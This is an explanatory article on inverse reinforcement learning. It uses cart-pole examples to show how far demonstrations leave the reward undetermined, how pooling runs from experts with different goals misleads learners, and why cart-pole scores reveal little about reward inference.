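# How learners infer reward from demonstrations when experts pursue different goals

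## What a single expert's behaviour reveals about reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that tries to work out what an expert wants from what the expert does. The learner starts with demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of the situations the expert met and the actions the expert took. It then looks for a reward function under which those actions make sense. A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each situation and action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a programmer supplies the reward function and the computer searches for good actions.

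The question of what an expert's behaviour reveals about reward predates the term "inverse reinforcement learning" (IRL). Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace it to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether an observer could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost function from the behaviour of an optimal controller. Economists took up similar questions in the 1970s and still study them with "dynamic discrete choice" models. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that these models are, once the scales match, the same probabilistic model that many IRL researchers use.

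Most inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods assume one expert with one goal, but real demonstrations often come from several people, who may differ in their goals or skill. Even unlimited demonstrations from one expert leave the reward partly undetermined, and what a second expert adds depends on how much the first reveals.

### Cart-pole as a decision problem

Researchers usually describe the expert's situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities T(s'|s,a), a reward function r(s,a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. T(s'|s,a) is the probability of reaching state s' after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

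Cart-pole is a standard small example. A pole is hinged to the top of a cart that slides along a frictionless track, and pushing the cart is the only way to keep the pole up. In the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, a simulated version, the state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Each starts at a random value between −0.05 and 0.05. The two actions push the cart left or right with a fixed force. A run ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees from vertical, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the middle of the track, or after 500 steps. The standard reward is +1 for every step, including the one on which the run fails, so the maximum total is 500.

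A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The expert tries to maximize the expected discounted total reward, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The discount factor γ sets how far ahead the expert looks. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one, and with γ = 0.99, about nine tenths as much.

Two further quantities do most of the work in what follows. The value V(s) is the discounted total that the expert can expect from state s onwards. The action value is the total that the expert can expect after a particular first action:

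Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s')]

Here E[V(s')] is the average value of the next state. Anyone who knows the best achievable Q can act optimally by taking the action with the highest Q in each state, as Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues explain in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026). An observer must work in reverse, using the expert's actions as evidence about Q, but Q combines the immediate reward with the value of the future.

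### Copying the actions or inferring the reward

The most direct way to use demonstrations is behaviour cloning, in which the learner fits a policy by supervised learning, with the recorded states as inputs and the expert's actions as labels. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) point out in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that behaviour cloning needs no access to the environment. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) requires the learner to know or simulate the environment's transitions to work out which policy a candidate reward would produce.

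The usual reason to infer an expert's reward, rather than just copy the expert's behaviour, is that the reward can still apply when conditions change. If someone fits the cart with a heavier pole, the expert's old pushes may be wrong, but the goal is still to keep the pole up. Cao and colleagues compare this with the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that people's decision rules change with their circumstances, so a pattern fitted to old behaviour predicts new behaviour poorly. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a tax on financial transactions, whose effect an analyst can assess only by knowing investors' preferences for trading.

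Sometimes the reward itself is of interest. Kang mentions health economists who observe doctors' treatment decisions and want to quantify how the doctors weigh risk against benefit.

A third reason is that goals are hard to write down. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of driving, since few drivers could state exactly how they trade off the things they care about. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about complex real-world tasks in general. For AI systems, this is partly a safety problem. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) argues that an autonomous system has to align its values with those of the people around it to help them without unwarranted risk.

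All of these uses require the inferred reward to be the expert's own, or close enough to it for the purpose.

### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterises the set of all rewards for which an observed policy is optimal. It finds that this set is large, a problem it calls degeneracy. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the condition a reward must meet to belong to the set, for rewards that depend only on the state.

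Write R for the list of rewards, one per state, and P_a for the table of transition probabilities under action a. Suppose the expert takes action a₁ everywhere (relabelling the actions state by state makes this possible). The expert's policy is optimal exactly when no other action leads to better states on average, so P_a₁V ≥ P_aV for every a. The values follow from the rewards by V = (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. Putting the two together gives

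(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

Any R that satisfies these inequalities fully explains the expert's behaviour. The all-zero reward satisfies them, as does any other constant reward, because every policy then earns the same return.

More sensible rewards are also hard to tell apart. Multiplying the reward by a positive number scales every total by the same factor, so the best policy stays the same. If the run never ends, adding a constant c to the reward at every step adds c/(1 − γ) to every total, which also leaves the best policy unchanged. Cart-pole runs, however, end when the pole falls. Subtracting 2 from the standard reward makes the expert lose 1 per step until then, so the best policy is to drop the pole at once. Adding a constant is sure to preserve the best policy here only if the expert keeps receiving it after the pole falls.

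Potential shaping is a subtler change. It adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s', where Φ is any function of the state. Over a run, these additions cancel in pairs, leaving only −Φ of the starting state, which the expert cannot influence. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that shaping, like positive rescaling, preserves the optimal policy in any environment. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other change can lead to a worse policy.

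In the Farama Foundation's cart-pole software, the standard reward is 1 for every step, including the step on which the run fails. An optional second reward is 0 for every ordinary step and −1 for the failing step. With γ = 0.99 and no 500-step cap, the second reward can be turned into the first by multiplying it by 99 and then shaping it with Φ = −100 while the pole is up and Φ = 0 after a failure. An ordinary step then earns 0 − 99 + 100 = 1, and a failing step earns −99 + 0 + 100 = 1. An expert who is optimal for either reward is therefore optimal for both, and no recording of such an expert can show which one the expert was optimising.

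### One free number per state

An optimal expert's behaviour shows only which action is best. If an expert sometimes takes the second-best action, how often they do so also indicates how much better the best action is. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) often model such an expert as soft-optimal, meaning that the expert maximises reward plus a bonus for variety. The bonus in each state is the entropy of the policy, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), multiplied by a number λ that sets how much variety counts. The entropy is largest when all actions are equally likely.

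The best policy for such an expert has a simple form, which Kang derives by maximising the expected action value plus entropy over all ways of spreading probability across the actions:

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ), with V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ)

As λ shrinks towards zero the expert almost always takes the best action. As it grows, the choice approaches a coin toss.

Now take logarithms and substitute the definition of Q. The result is λ log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s')] − V(s), and moving terms across gives the reward:

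r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s')]

With enough data, the learner can estimate π and the transitions by counting. It cannot observe the expert's values, and Cao and colleagues prove that it cannot deduce them either, because any function v put into this formula yields a reward for which the observed policy is soft-optimal.

The proof is mostly substitution. If r is built from an arbitrary v, then r(s,a) + γE[v(s')] equals λ log π(a|s) + v(s). Substituting this into the equation for V gives λ log Σ π(a|s) exp(v(s)/λ), which equals v(s) because the probabilities add up to one. So v solves the equation that defines the expert's values. Kang shows that this equation has only one solution, so v is the value function for the new reward and π is the corresponding policy.

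Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the action probabilities in each state must sum to one. This leaves n free numbers, one per state. Longer recordings do not help, since the argument already assumes perfect knowledge of the policy. The ambiguity also remains when the states are continuous, as they are in cart-pole. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) proves the same formula for that setting.

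The free part of the formula, v(s) − γE[v(s')], is potential shaping with Φ = −v. Shaping, which here includes added constants, is therefore the only ambiguity in the reward of a soft-optimal expert. The reward's scale is no longer ambiguous, because an expert with doubled rewards makes fewer mistakes. However, the learner can determine the scale only if it knows λ, which it usually does not for human experts.

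A simplified version of cart-pole shows how much the free numbers can matter. It has no pole and only two states, cart on the left and cart on the right. Pushing the cart left or right always puts it on that side. Let γ = 0.5 and λ = 1, and let the expert push right with probability 3/4 in both states. Both of the following rewards fit this behaviour.

| Cart is on the | Push | Expert's probability | Push reward | Place reward |
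|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| left | right | 0.75 | 1.10 | 0 |
| right | left | 0.25 | 0 | 2.20 |
| right | right | 0.75 | 1.10 | 2.20 |

Under the push reward, the expert likes pushing right. Both states have the same value (2.77), so future value doesn't affect the choice, and an advantage of 1.10 makes a right push e^1.10 = 3 times as likely as a left one. Under the place reward, the expert likes being on the right. The push itself earns nothing extra, but the right side has a value of 4.97, compared with 2.77 for the left. Discounting halves the difference of 2.20 to 1.10, so a right push is again three times as likely. The formula reproduces any cell of the table. For example, for a right push from the left under the place reward, log 0.75 + 2.77 − 0.5 × 4.97 comes to 0.

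Suppose someone now reverses the controls, so that each push moves the cart in the opposite direction. A learner that plans with the push reward keeps pushing right, and the cart spends three quarters of its time on the left. A learner that plans with the place reward switches to pushing left and keeps the cart mostly on the right. Even perfect data from the original cart cannot show which learner is doing what the expert would have wanted.

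The two learners behave identically under the original wiring. Skalse and colleagues generalise this observation, treating the ambiguity in a source of data as harmless for a given use if all the rewards that fit the data give the same result in that use. The ambiguity is harmless for imitation in the original environment, but it can matter when the learned reward is transferred to changed dynamics, as in the example of the crossed wires.

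A learner can identify the reward with information beyond one expert's behaviour. If the learner knows that the reward depends only on where the cart is, only the place reward remains possible, apart from an added constant. Econometricians sometimes fix the reward of one "anchor" action in every state, which supplies exactly the n missing numbers. A second expert with the same goal but a different discount factor or different transitions can also provide the missing information, if a rank condition derived by Rolland and colleagues holds.

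### Choosing one reward from the set

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, define the feasible set as all rewards consistent with the expert's policy under a stated model of behaviour, such as optimal or soft-optimal. The set is unbounded, and to act in a new environment a learner must derive a single policy from it. Planning with an arbitrary reward from the set works if that reward happens to be right, but Lazzati and Metelli cite several experiments in which such methods failed to generalise. Planning for the worst-case reward is safer, but they consider it potentially too cautious and generally hard to compute. Most well-known methods add a rule for selecting among the rewards.

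Ng and Russell used a maximum-margin principle, which favours the reward that most separates the expert's policy from the alternatives. Their learner adds up how much the expert would lose by deviating and maximises the total. Since doubling the reward doubles this total, the method needs a cap on the reward, as lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain. A further penalty favours rewards that are zero in most states, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* illustrates. The result is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. Ng and Russell call the principle a heuristic, which seems right, because it rules out the all-zero reward but the demonstrations give no evidence that experts' true rewards have large margins.

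Abbeel and Ng gave up on finding the true reward. They assume that it is a weighted sum of known features, r(s,a) = θ·φ(s,a), where φ might list the cart's distance from the centre and the pole's angle, and θ holds the unknown weights. The feature expectations of a policy, μ(π), are the average discounted totals of those features, so the policy's expected total reward is θ·μ(π). A learner whose feature expectations equal the expert's therefore earns the same expected total reward as the expert, whatever the weights are. This is a strong guarantee for imitation, but it does not help identify the weights, since many different weights may be compatible with the match.

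Many policies can match the expert's features as well. The maximum-entropy method, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, takes the most random of them, and that policy turns out to be soft-optimal for some θ. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour write the fitting problem as minimising J*(θ) − θ·μ_E, where J*(θ) is the best total (reward plus entropy bonus) that any policy can reach under weights θ, and μ_E stands for the expert's feature expectations. The slope of J* is the feature expectations μ_θ of the learner's own soft-optimal policy. Each step downhill therefore moves the weights by

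θ ← θ + η(μ_E − μ_θ)

where η is a small step size. If the expert's cart spends more time near the centre than the learner's does, the weight on being near the centre goes up. The learner plans again with the new weights, compares again, and stops when the two sets of averages agree.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the problem is convex, so the procedure cannot get stuck in a poor local solution, and that the squared error in the weights θ shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n demonstrations. This does not contradict the single-expert theorem, because their error measure excludes directions in θ that leave the behaviour unchanged. Whether the weights are identifiable depends on the features. If no weighted sum of features amounts to potential shaping, the data determine θ, but only because the choice of features removed the ambiguity.

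*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) represents this ambiguity as a probability distribution over rewards instead of choosing a single one. The learner starts with a prior probability for each reward and updates it on the expert's actions. The update cannot separate rewards that predict the same actions. In the two-state example, the odds between the push reward and the place reward therefore stay the same, and any preference for one over the other comes from the prior.

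A prior that gives equal weight to every reward with entries between −1 and 1 can favour some policies before the learner sees any data. Lazzati and Metelli prove that in some environments, one policy is optimal for a larger share of these rewards than another. To remove this bias, they limit the values V and the advantages Q − V instead of the rewards, so that every policy is optimal for the same share. They then average the rewards in the feasible set that fall within those limits.

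That average, the reward centroid, has a closed form. For an optimal expert, it is 1 for the action the expert takes in a visited state and 0 for the others. For a soft-optimal expert, it is log π(a|s) after rescaling, which is Cao and colleagues' formula with v set to zero everywhere. In the original environment, a policy that is optimal for the centroid is also optimal for the expert's true reward. Lazzati and Metelli also tested the centroid on a ten-by-ten grid where the arrow actions moved the agent in the opposite direction from before, much like the crossed wires. The learner tended to replay the expert's actions in the states the expert had visited. In the two-state example, the centroid equals the push reward up to a constant, so the learner would replay the expert's actions there too.

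This is a well-argued default, but it brings the learner most of the way back to copying. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that entropy-regularised IRL over rewards of the form β log p, where p is a policy and β corresponds to λ, is equivalent to fitting p by maximum likelihood, which is behaviour cloning. Belomestny and colleagues select a reward by least squares instead, and say that this step picks a representative of the compatible rewards without removing the ambiguity. Without further assumptions, the learner can infer little from one expert beyond the expert's policy.

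### How experts can differ

These results all assume a single reward, discount factor, λ and set of transitions. A second expert may differ in any of these, or obey a limit that the first ignores. Some of these differences let the learner work out the missing numbers, while others leave it with more unknowns.

| What differs | Part of the model | Example in cart-pole |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Reward r | One expert only balances; another also drives to a target position |
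| Constraint | A cost whose total must stay below a threshold | One expert keeps off part of the track |
| Horizon | Discount factor γ | One expert plans a few steps ahead, another a few hundred |
| Surroundings | Transitions T | One expert has a longer pole |
| Style | Weights on secondary features | One expert keeps the cart slow; another lets it race |
| Skill | λ, or distance from the best policy | A novice often pushes the wrong way |
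| Labels | Whether the learner knows who produced each run | Runs from two experts sit in one file without names |

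## Cart-pole with one expert who balances and one who drives to a target position

Two experts can balance the pole equally well and still have different goals. A balancer wants to keep the pole upright with little effort and doesn't care where the cart is. A target-seeker also wants the cart to stand at a target position x* on the track. A learner who watches only the pole will have trouble telling them apart. Watching the cart's movements helps, but still leaves much of each expert's reward undetermined.

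### The two experts near upright

The standard cart-pole software allows only a push left or a push right, each with a fixed force. The mathematics is simpler if a push can have any strength and the pole leans only slightly, because the equations of motion are then nearly linear. Control engineers work with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. A linear-quadratic regulator is a controller that minimises a quadratic cost in a linear system.

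Let x be the cart's position, φ the pole's lean to the right in radians, and u the acceleration that the expert gives the cart. Treat the pole as a weight on a light rod, and choose units in which gravity and the rod's length both equal 1. With dots for rates of change, the equations are

ẍ = u and φ̈ = φ − u

A leaning pole falls faster the further it leans, and accelerating the cart towards the lean brings the pole back. Suppose the balancer minimises the total of φ² + u² over time, while the target-seeker minimises the total of (x − x*)² + φ² + u². The best policy for each objective is a weighted sum of the four state variables plus a constant, where the fixed weights are called feedback gains. Solving the two problems gives the following gains.

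| Expert | Cart position | Cart velocity | Pole angle | Pole's angular velocity | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancer | 0 | 0 | 2.41 | 2.20 | 0 |
| Target-seeker, x* = 1 | 1 | 3.46 | 7 | 6.93 | −1 |

The balancer ignores the cart's position and velocity, which affect neither the balancer's cost nor the pole's motion. As a result, if the cart starts at rest with the pole leaning by 0.05, the balancer rights the pole but leaves the cart coasting indefinitely at a speed of about 0.08.

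The target-seeker stops pushing permanently only when the cart is at rest at x* with the pole upright. A learner can therefore read x* from the resting point or, if it knows the gains, compute it as minus the constant divided by the position gain, here 1. The first push is misleading, however, because it moves the cart away from the target. A target-seeker that starts at rest at 0 with a target of 1 first accelerates the cart to the left with strength 1, which tips the pole to the right so that the cart can follow it. A learner has to plan ahead, as inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) does, to see that pushing left helps the cart reach a target on the right.

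### How much of the cost the gains determine

A general quadratic cost for cart-pole has eleven weights: four on the squares of the state variables, six on their products, and one on effort. Rescaling all of them together leaves the controller unchanged, so at most ten ratios matter, but the controller's four gains are too few to determine ten ratios.

*Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) proves a general limit of this sort for experts who plan a fixed number of steps ahead, carry out the first action, and then plan again. With n state variables and m actions, perfect data can identify at most m(n + 1) numbers. For cart-pole the limit is five, one for each of the four gains and one for the constant, and the learner needs at least five recorded pushes to find them. If the cost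 contains no target or other linear term, the limit falls to four.

If the learner assumes that the cost has no product terms, the four gains are exactly enough to determine the four remaining ratios. In the units used here, for example, the weight on position divided by the weight on effort equals the square of the position gain, so the learner correctly gets 1 for the target-seeker and 0 for the balancer.

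Once the cost can include product terms, other costs fit the demonstrations equally well. Let y = (x − x*) + φ, the distance of the pole's tip from the target, and add ẏ² + yφ to the target-seeker's cost. The equations of motion imply that ÿ = φ, so the added term is exactly the rate of change of yẏ. This is the previous section's potential shaping in quadratic form, so over runs that end at rest both costs produce the same push in every state, even though the new one appears to add a preference for keeping the tip slow. There are six independent additions of this kind, the ten ratios minus the four gains. With a longer pole, ÿ no longer equals φ, and the two costs produce different pushes.

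A known deadline can remove some of this ambiguity. If the run stops at a fixed time, the total of the added term depends on yẏ at that time. The expert can influence this value, so the two costs lead to different pushes near the end. *Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2018) proves that only one matrix of state weights fits the changing gains over a run of at least n + 2 time points (six for cart-pole). For costs with a stated structure and scale, *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse Linear Quadratic Regulation* (2026) derives an index that, when positive, guarantees a unique answer.

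In a 1964 paper, Kalman asked the more basic question of which controllers are optimal for any such cost at all. His answer for systems with a single control input uses the "return difference", which is a small oscillation added to the push minus the signal that comes back round the loop. He showed that a stabilising controller is optimal for some cost on states and effort, without products between the two, only if the return difference is at least as large as the added oscillation at every frequency.

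For an expert who responds only to the pole, the test is whether, in the units used here, the angle gain is at least 2 and the square of the angular-velocity gain is at least twice the angle gain. The balancer passes, since 2.20² is about 2 × 2.41. An expert with gains of 7 and 3 also keeps the pole up but fails the test, because 3² is less than 2 × 7, so no cost of this kind explains that expert exactly. The same may well be true of people who balance a pole competently.

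Allowing the cost to include products of the state and the push can avoid the problem. *Constrained Controller and Observer Design by Inverse Optimality* (2020) proves that every stabilising linear controller is then optimal for some positive quadratic cost. The construction treats the expert's controller as part of the machine and penalises any additional action. In effect, it assumes that the expert prefers whatever actions it takes, which fits any data but gives little help in finding a goal behind the pushes.

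An inferred cost can predict an expert's behavior better than a copied policy, even when the cost is imperfectly identified. Jin and colleagues tested this on a system with one position and one velocity, in effect a cart without a pole. Their expert planned ten steps ahead, and the learner saw eight pushes. The learner had to infer three weights from a policy with only two gains, so it could not identify all three. Jin and colleagues then predicted what the expert would do if it planned only four or two steps ahead. Over 1,000 new states, replanning with the inferred cost gave average errors of 0.16 and 0.38, compared with 0.70 and 1.86 for copying the old gains. Adding 5% noise to the recorded pushes made little difference. The test covers only one small linear system and one kind of change.

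### Runs that stay at the centre

If the target-seeker's target is the centre of the track, x* = 0, and the cart starts there at rest with the pole upright, neither the target-seeker nor the balancer pushes. An hour of such data repeats the same state and the same zero push.

Jin and colleagues give a general rule that a new state adds no information about the cost if it lies in the affine hull of the states already seen. The affine hull is the smallest flat space that contains those states (a line for two different points, a plane for three points not on one line). Every cost that fits the earlier pushes also predicts the expert's push anywhere in that space.

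Small disturbances of the pole may not be enough to tell a target-seeker from a balancer. The target-seeker responds to a lean more strongly than the balancer, with a gain of 7 instead of 2.41. But a stricter balancer, with a weight of 35 on the squared angle and 34 on the squared angular velocity, has exactly the same two pole gains as the target-seeker. These two experts therefore push identically while the cart stands at the centre, whatever the pole's angle and angular velocity.

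The two experts' pushes start to differ once the cart moves, but the difference is small in a short run near the centre. The standard software starts the cart within 0.05 of the centre. At that distance the position term contributes at most 0.05 to the target-seeker's push, while a pole lean of 0.05 contributes 0.35. A little noise in the expert's actions could easily hide the position term. If the cart starts at rest one unit from the centre with the pole upright, the target-seeker pushes with strength 1 and the balancer does not push.

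If the learner knows the weights and lacks only the target, it can infer the target from one exact observation of a push. For example, a target-seeker who pushes with strength −1 from rest at 0 must have a target of 1. Jin and colleagues prove that when only the linear part of the cost is unknown, observations after the first add no information.

### What happens when the learner pools the runs

Suppose a file contains equally many runs from a balancer and from a target-seeker with x* = 1. All the runs start near 0, and the learner assumes that one expert produced them all. To keep the arithmetic short, we reduce each run to the cart's final position. The balancer's cart drifts a little, and its final positions average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The target-seeker's final positions average 1 with the same standard deviation.

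Give these numbers to a maximum-entropy learner whose features are x and x². Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024), in *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that matching features of this kind means matching the mean and variance of the data. The mean of the pooled positions is 0.5. Their variance is the scatter within each group plus the squared distance of each group from the overall mean:

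0.2² + 0.5² = 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29

The most random distribution with this mean and variance is a bell curve, and its logarithm is the inferred reward, apart from a constant:

r(x) = −(x − 0.5)²/(2 × 0.29) = −1.72(x − 0.5)²

The same calculation for either group alone gives a weight of 1/(2 × 0.04) = 12.5, about seven times as large. The learner has inferred a single expert with a weak preference for 0.5, although only about 2% of the recorded runs end within 0.1 of that position. The fitted bell curve puts 15% of runs there. It also puts about 6% of runs below −0.5 or above 1.5, ten times the share in the data. A learner that maximises the inferred reward always stops at 0.5, which is half a unit short of the target-seeker's goal and requires movement that the balancer doesn't need.

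The weight of 12.5 is already wrong for the balancer, who has no preference for 0 and ended there because the runs were short. A learner that uses whole runs can avoid that mistake, because a policy that ignores position also finishes near 0 when it starts there. Using whole runs doesn't solve the pooling problem, because a quadratic reward of this kind has only one best position and the data have two clusters.

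A more flexible reward, made with higher powers of x or a neural network, improves the fit but still doesn't describe what either expert wants. With enough flexibility, the learner finds a reward with peaks close to 0 and 1, each about 2.4 higher than the valley between them. Drawing final positions with probability proportional to the exponential of this reward reproduces the data perfectly. But the reward describes a single agent who is indifferent between the two positions, whereas the target-seeker wants only one of them and the balancer wants neither.

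The error shows when the learner plans. If movement takes effort and both peaks are equally good, the best plan is usually to go to the nearer one. A cart that starts at 0 stays there, and a cart that starts at 0.9 goes to 1, regardless of whom the learner is trying to help. More runs would not correct this, because the reward already fits the pooled positions exactly. The learner doesn't know that each run belongs entirely to one expert. The highway example below covers methods for sorting unlabelled runs, which are meant to provide this information.

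Behaviour cloning goes wrong in another way. It needs the recorded pushes as well as the final positions, so this example uses the full runs. If a cloner fits one linear controller by least squares, and both experts' runs cover the same states equally, the result is the average of the two rows in the table of gains. The position gain becomes 0.5 and the constant −0.5, so the cart comes to rest at 1. The clone drives to the target every time and doesn't reproduce the balancer's indifference to position. It drives more slowly than the target-seeker because the balancer's zeros weaken the pull towards the target without moving the target. If the first expert had instead been a target-seeker for 0, with the same gains as the other, the clone would have stopped at 0.5.

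In practice, only the target-seeker spends much time near 1. A flexible cloner would mix the two policies near 0 and copy the target-seeker near 1, so it would probably also end up at the target. A cloner that learns probabilities for left and right pushes does no better, because it draws a new push at every step instead of choosing one expert for the whole run, and over many steps the cart responds roughly to the average push.

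### Why a high cart-pole score proves little

The usual way to evaluate a learned reward is to train a policy on it and measure how long the pole stays up. This would miss every error described above, because a competent balancer, a target-seeker with a target of 1, and a learner that always drives to 0.5 can all reach the maximum of 500 steps.

The score is even less informative because the rule for ending runs already contains most of the task. A fall ends the run and all further reward, so any constant positive reward makes it worthwhile to keep the pole up as long as possible. According to the documentation of imitation, an open-source library of imitation-learning algorithms, a learner can solve cart-pole by finding a single bit of information, the sign of the reward.

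Some algorithms get the sign of the reward right because their reward formula fixes it in advance. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a classifier learns to distinguish the expert's steps from the learner's. It outputs D, the estimated probability that a step came from the expert, and the learner gets more reward for steps with a high D. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) points out that a common choice of reward, −log(1 − D), can never be negative, so the learner gets a bonus for surviving whether or not the expert wanted to survive. The alternative, log D, is never positive, which encourages the learner to end the episode early.

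Kostrikov and colleagues show the harm with a task that has two ordinary states and a goal that ends the run. The expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal. A converged discriminator gives these two moves rewards of about 0.30 and 0.48, and gives close to 0 for moving from the second state back to the first. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route earns 0.30 + 0.99 × 0.48, or about 0.77. Going back once before finishing earns about 1.06. If the discriminator stayed fixed, a learner that moved between the two states forever would earn about 15 and never reach the goal.

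In cart-pole the same bias is an advantage, since survival is the task. According to the documentation of the imitation library, which cites a figure from Kostrikov and colleagues, GAIL reached about a third of the expert's score on another control task without any demonstrations. Such a score does not measure how well the algorithm learns from experts.

Kostrikov and colleagues correct the bias by adding a state that the agent enters when a run ends, and learning a reward for that state too. The discriminator can then give the end state a low reward if the expert avoids ending the run, or a high reward if the expert tries to end it. This improves imitation, but it does not make cart-pole a good test of reward inference, because the rule for ending runs still reveals the task. The correction only lets all algorithms exploit that rule equally, as stated in the documentation of the imitation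 library.

Later work treats this as a general problem. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, includes two that differ only in that every step earns +1 in the first and −1 in the second. An algorithm biased towards long runs does well on the first and badly on the second, so running both exposes the bias. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) recommends rewards that can take either sign. Kostrikov and colleagues had already found that agents trained with one such reward learn to end runs quickly, because early in training the discriminator easily recognises the learner's steps and most rewards are negative.

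This problem still occurs in robotics. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) describes agents that avoid completing manipulation tasks because they keep collecting reward while the run continues, and a fix that shifts the learned reward until it is always negative. The fix makes sense when a run ends in success, but in cart-pole, where a run ends in failure, it would give the learner a reason to drop the pole.

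A cleaner test keeps every run the same length, whatever happens to the pole. By default, the imitation library raises an error if a user tries to train GAIL on runs of variable length. It doesn't check this for behaviour cloning, which learns from individual steps and so cannot exploit the ending rule. Fixed-length runs would prevent GAIL from exploiting that rule too, but someone would still have to check where the cart goes to tell the two experts apart.

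### What published cart-pole experiments vary

Baimukashev and colleagues come closest to a direct test of reward inference on cart-pole. They trained an expert on the standard reward of +1 per step and recorded 200 runs. Their learner began with 14 candidate features: the four state variables and all their squares and pairwise products. It estimated each run's probability from how densely the data covered that run's states, then kept the features that best predicted this probability. Maximum-entropy IRL then found the weights for those features.

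The policy trained on the resulting reward averaged 454.9 over ten test runs. Using all the candidate features gave 114.71, and a hand-picked set gave 92.86. The four state variables alone gave 8.4, less than half of what random pushing earned in a separate experiment in *Zero-Shot Transfer in Imitation Learning* (Caudéran, Boeshertz and colleagues, 2023). The state variables failed because a reward that is linear in the pole's angle cannot score upright higher than both a left lean and a right lean.

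Feature selection clearly mattered here, but the score of 454.9 does not show that the learner recovered the expert's reward. The expert maximised a constant reward, and none of the candidate features is constant, so the inferred reward must have been a different function. It is also unclear how much of the gap between feature sets came from the features themselves. Without a constant term, a fitted reward could be negative in most of the states the cart visits, and ending the run early might then give a higher total reward. Baimukashev and colleagues plausibly attribute the poor result with all 14 features to noise or spurious correlations, but they would have needed fixed-length runs to rule out the sign of the reward as a cause.

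Caudéran and colleagues tested whether an imitator can cope with new colours. They trained an expert on images of cart-pole and imitated it with IQ-Learn, which fits action values to the demonstrations and derives both a policy and a reward from those values. Over 20 episodes, imitators in the same surroundings as their experts averaged 500.0 in one version of the task, and 467.9 and 458.3 in the other. The experts averaged between 430 and 452. The imitators matched or beat their experts, and scores this close to the maximum leave little room to measure anything else. When the background colour changed, the full transfer method scored 325.5, but the goal was the same, so the drop reflects a problem with recognising the scene.

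In *Augmented Q Imitation Learning (AQIL)*, Zhang and Agarwal (2020) imitated a hand-tuned controller and let the pole lean up to 50 degrees before a run ended. Their imitator averaged 593.1 after 250 training episodes and 681.91 after 500. The average rose to 1937.61 with 250 episodes of imitation followed by 250 of ordinary reinforcement learning. These numbers aren't comparable with the others because the pole could lean further and runs could last far beyond 500 steps. Zhang and Agarwal also wrote the reward themselves instead of inferring it, with 80% of the weight on matching the expert's action and 20% on keeping the pole upright.

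Human demonstrators vary, but not necessarily in their goals. Kalinowska, Prabhakar and colleagues (2021), in *Ergodic imitation*, used data from 24 novices who tried to swing a simulated pole up from hanging and balance it. Their learner tries to spend the same share of time in each region of the state space as the successful attempts did, and can also learn to avoid the regions where failed attempts spent their time. Policies learned from both kinds of attempt kept the pole up significantly longer than the novices' best attempts. Kalinowska and colleagues define the true task by the pole's angle and angular velocity alone, so a person who balances anywhere and a person who balances at a chosen spot are doing the same task.

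*Habitats* (2026), by Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, varies the goal. Language models write many reward functions for cart-pole and other environments, and a separate policy trains on each one. The system then scores every policy under every reward. However, it uses no demonstrations, and no learner infers which reward a policy was trained on.

| Experiment | Source of behaviour | What varies | Does the goal vary? |
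|---|---|---|---|
| Baimukashev and colleagues | One trained expert | Features available to the learner | No |
| Caudéran and colleagues | Trained experts | Colours | No |
| Zhang and Agarwal | One hand-tuned controller | Amount and type of training | No |
| Kalinowska and colleagues | 24 novices, plus expert runs | Skill and success | No |
| Bolouri and colleagues | Policies trained on many rewards | Reward function | Yes, but without reward inference |

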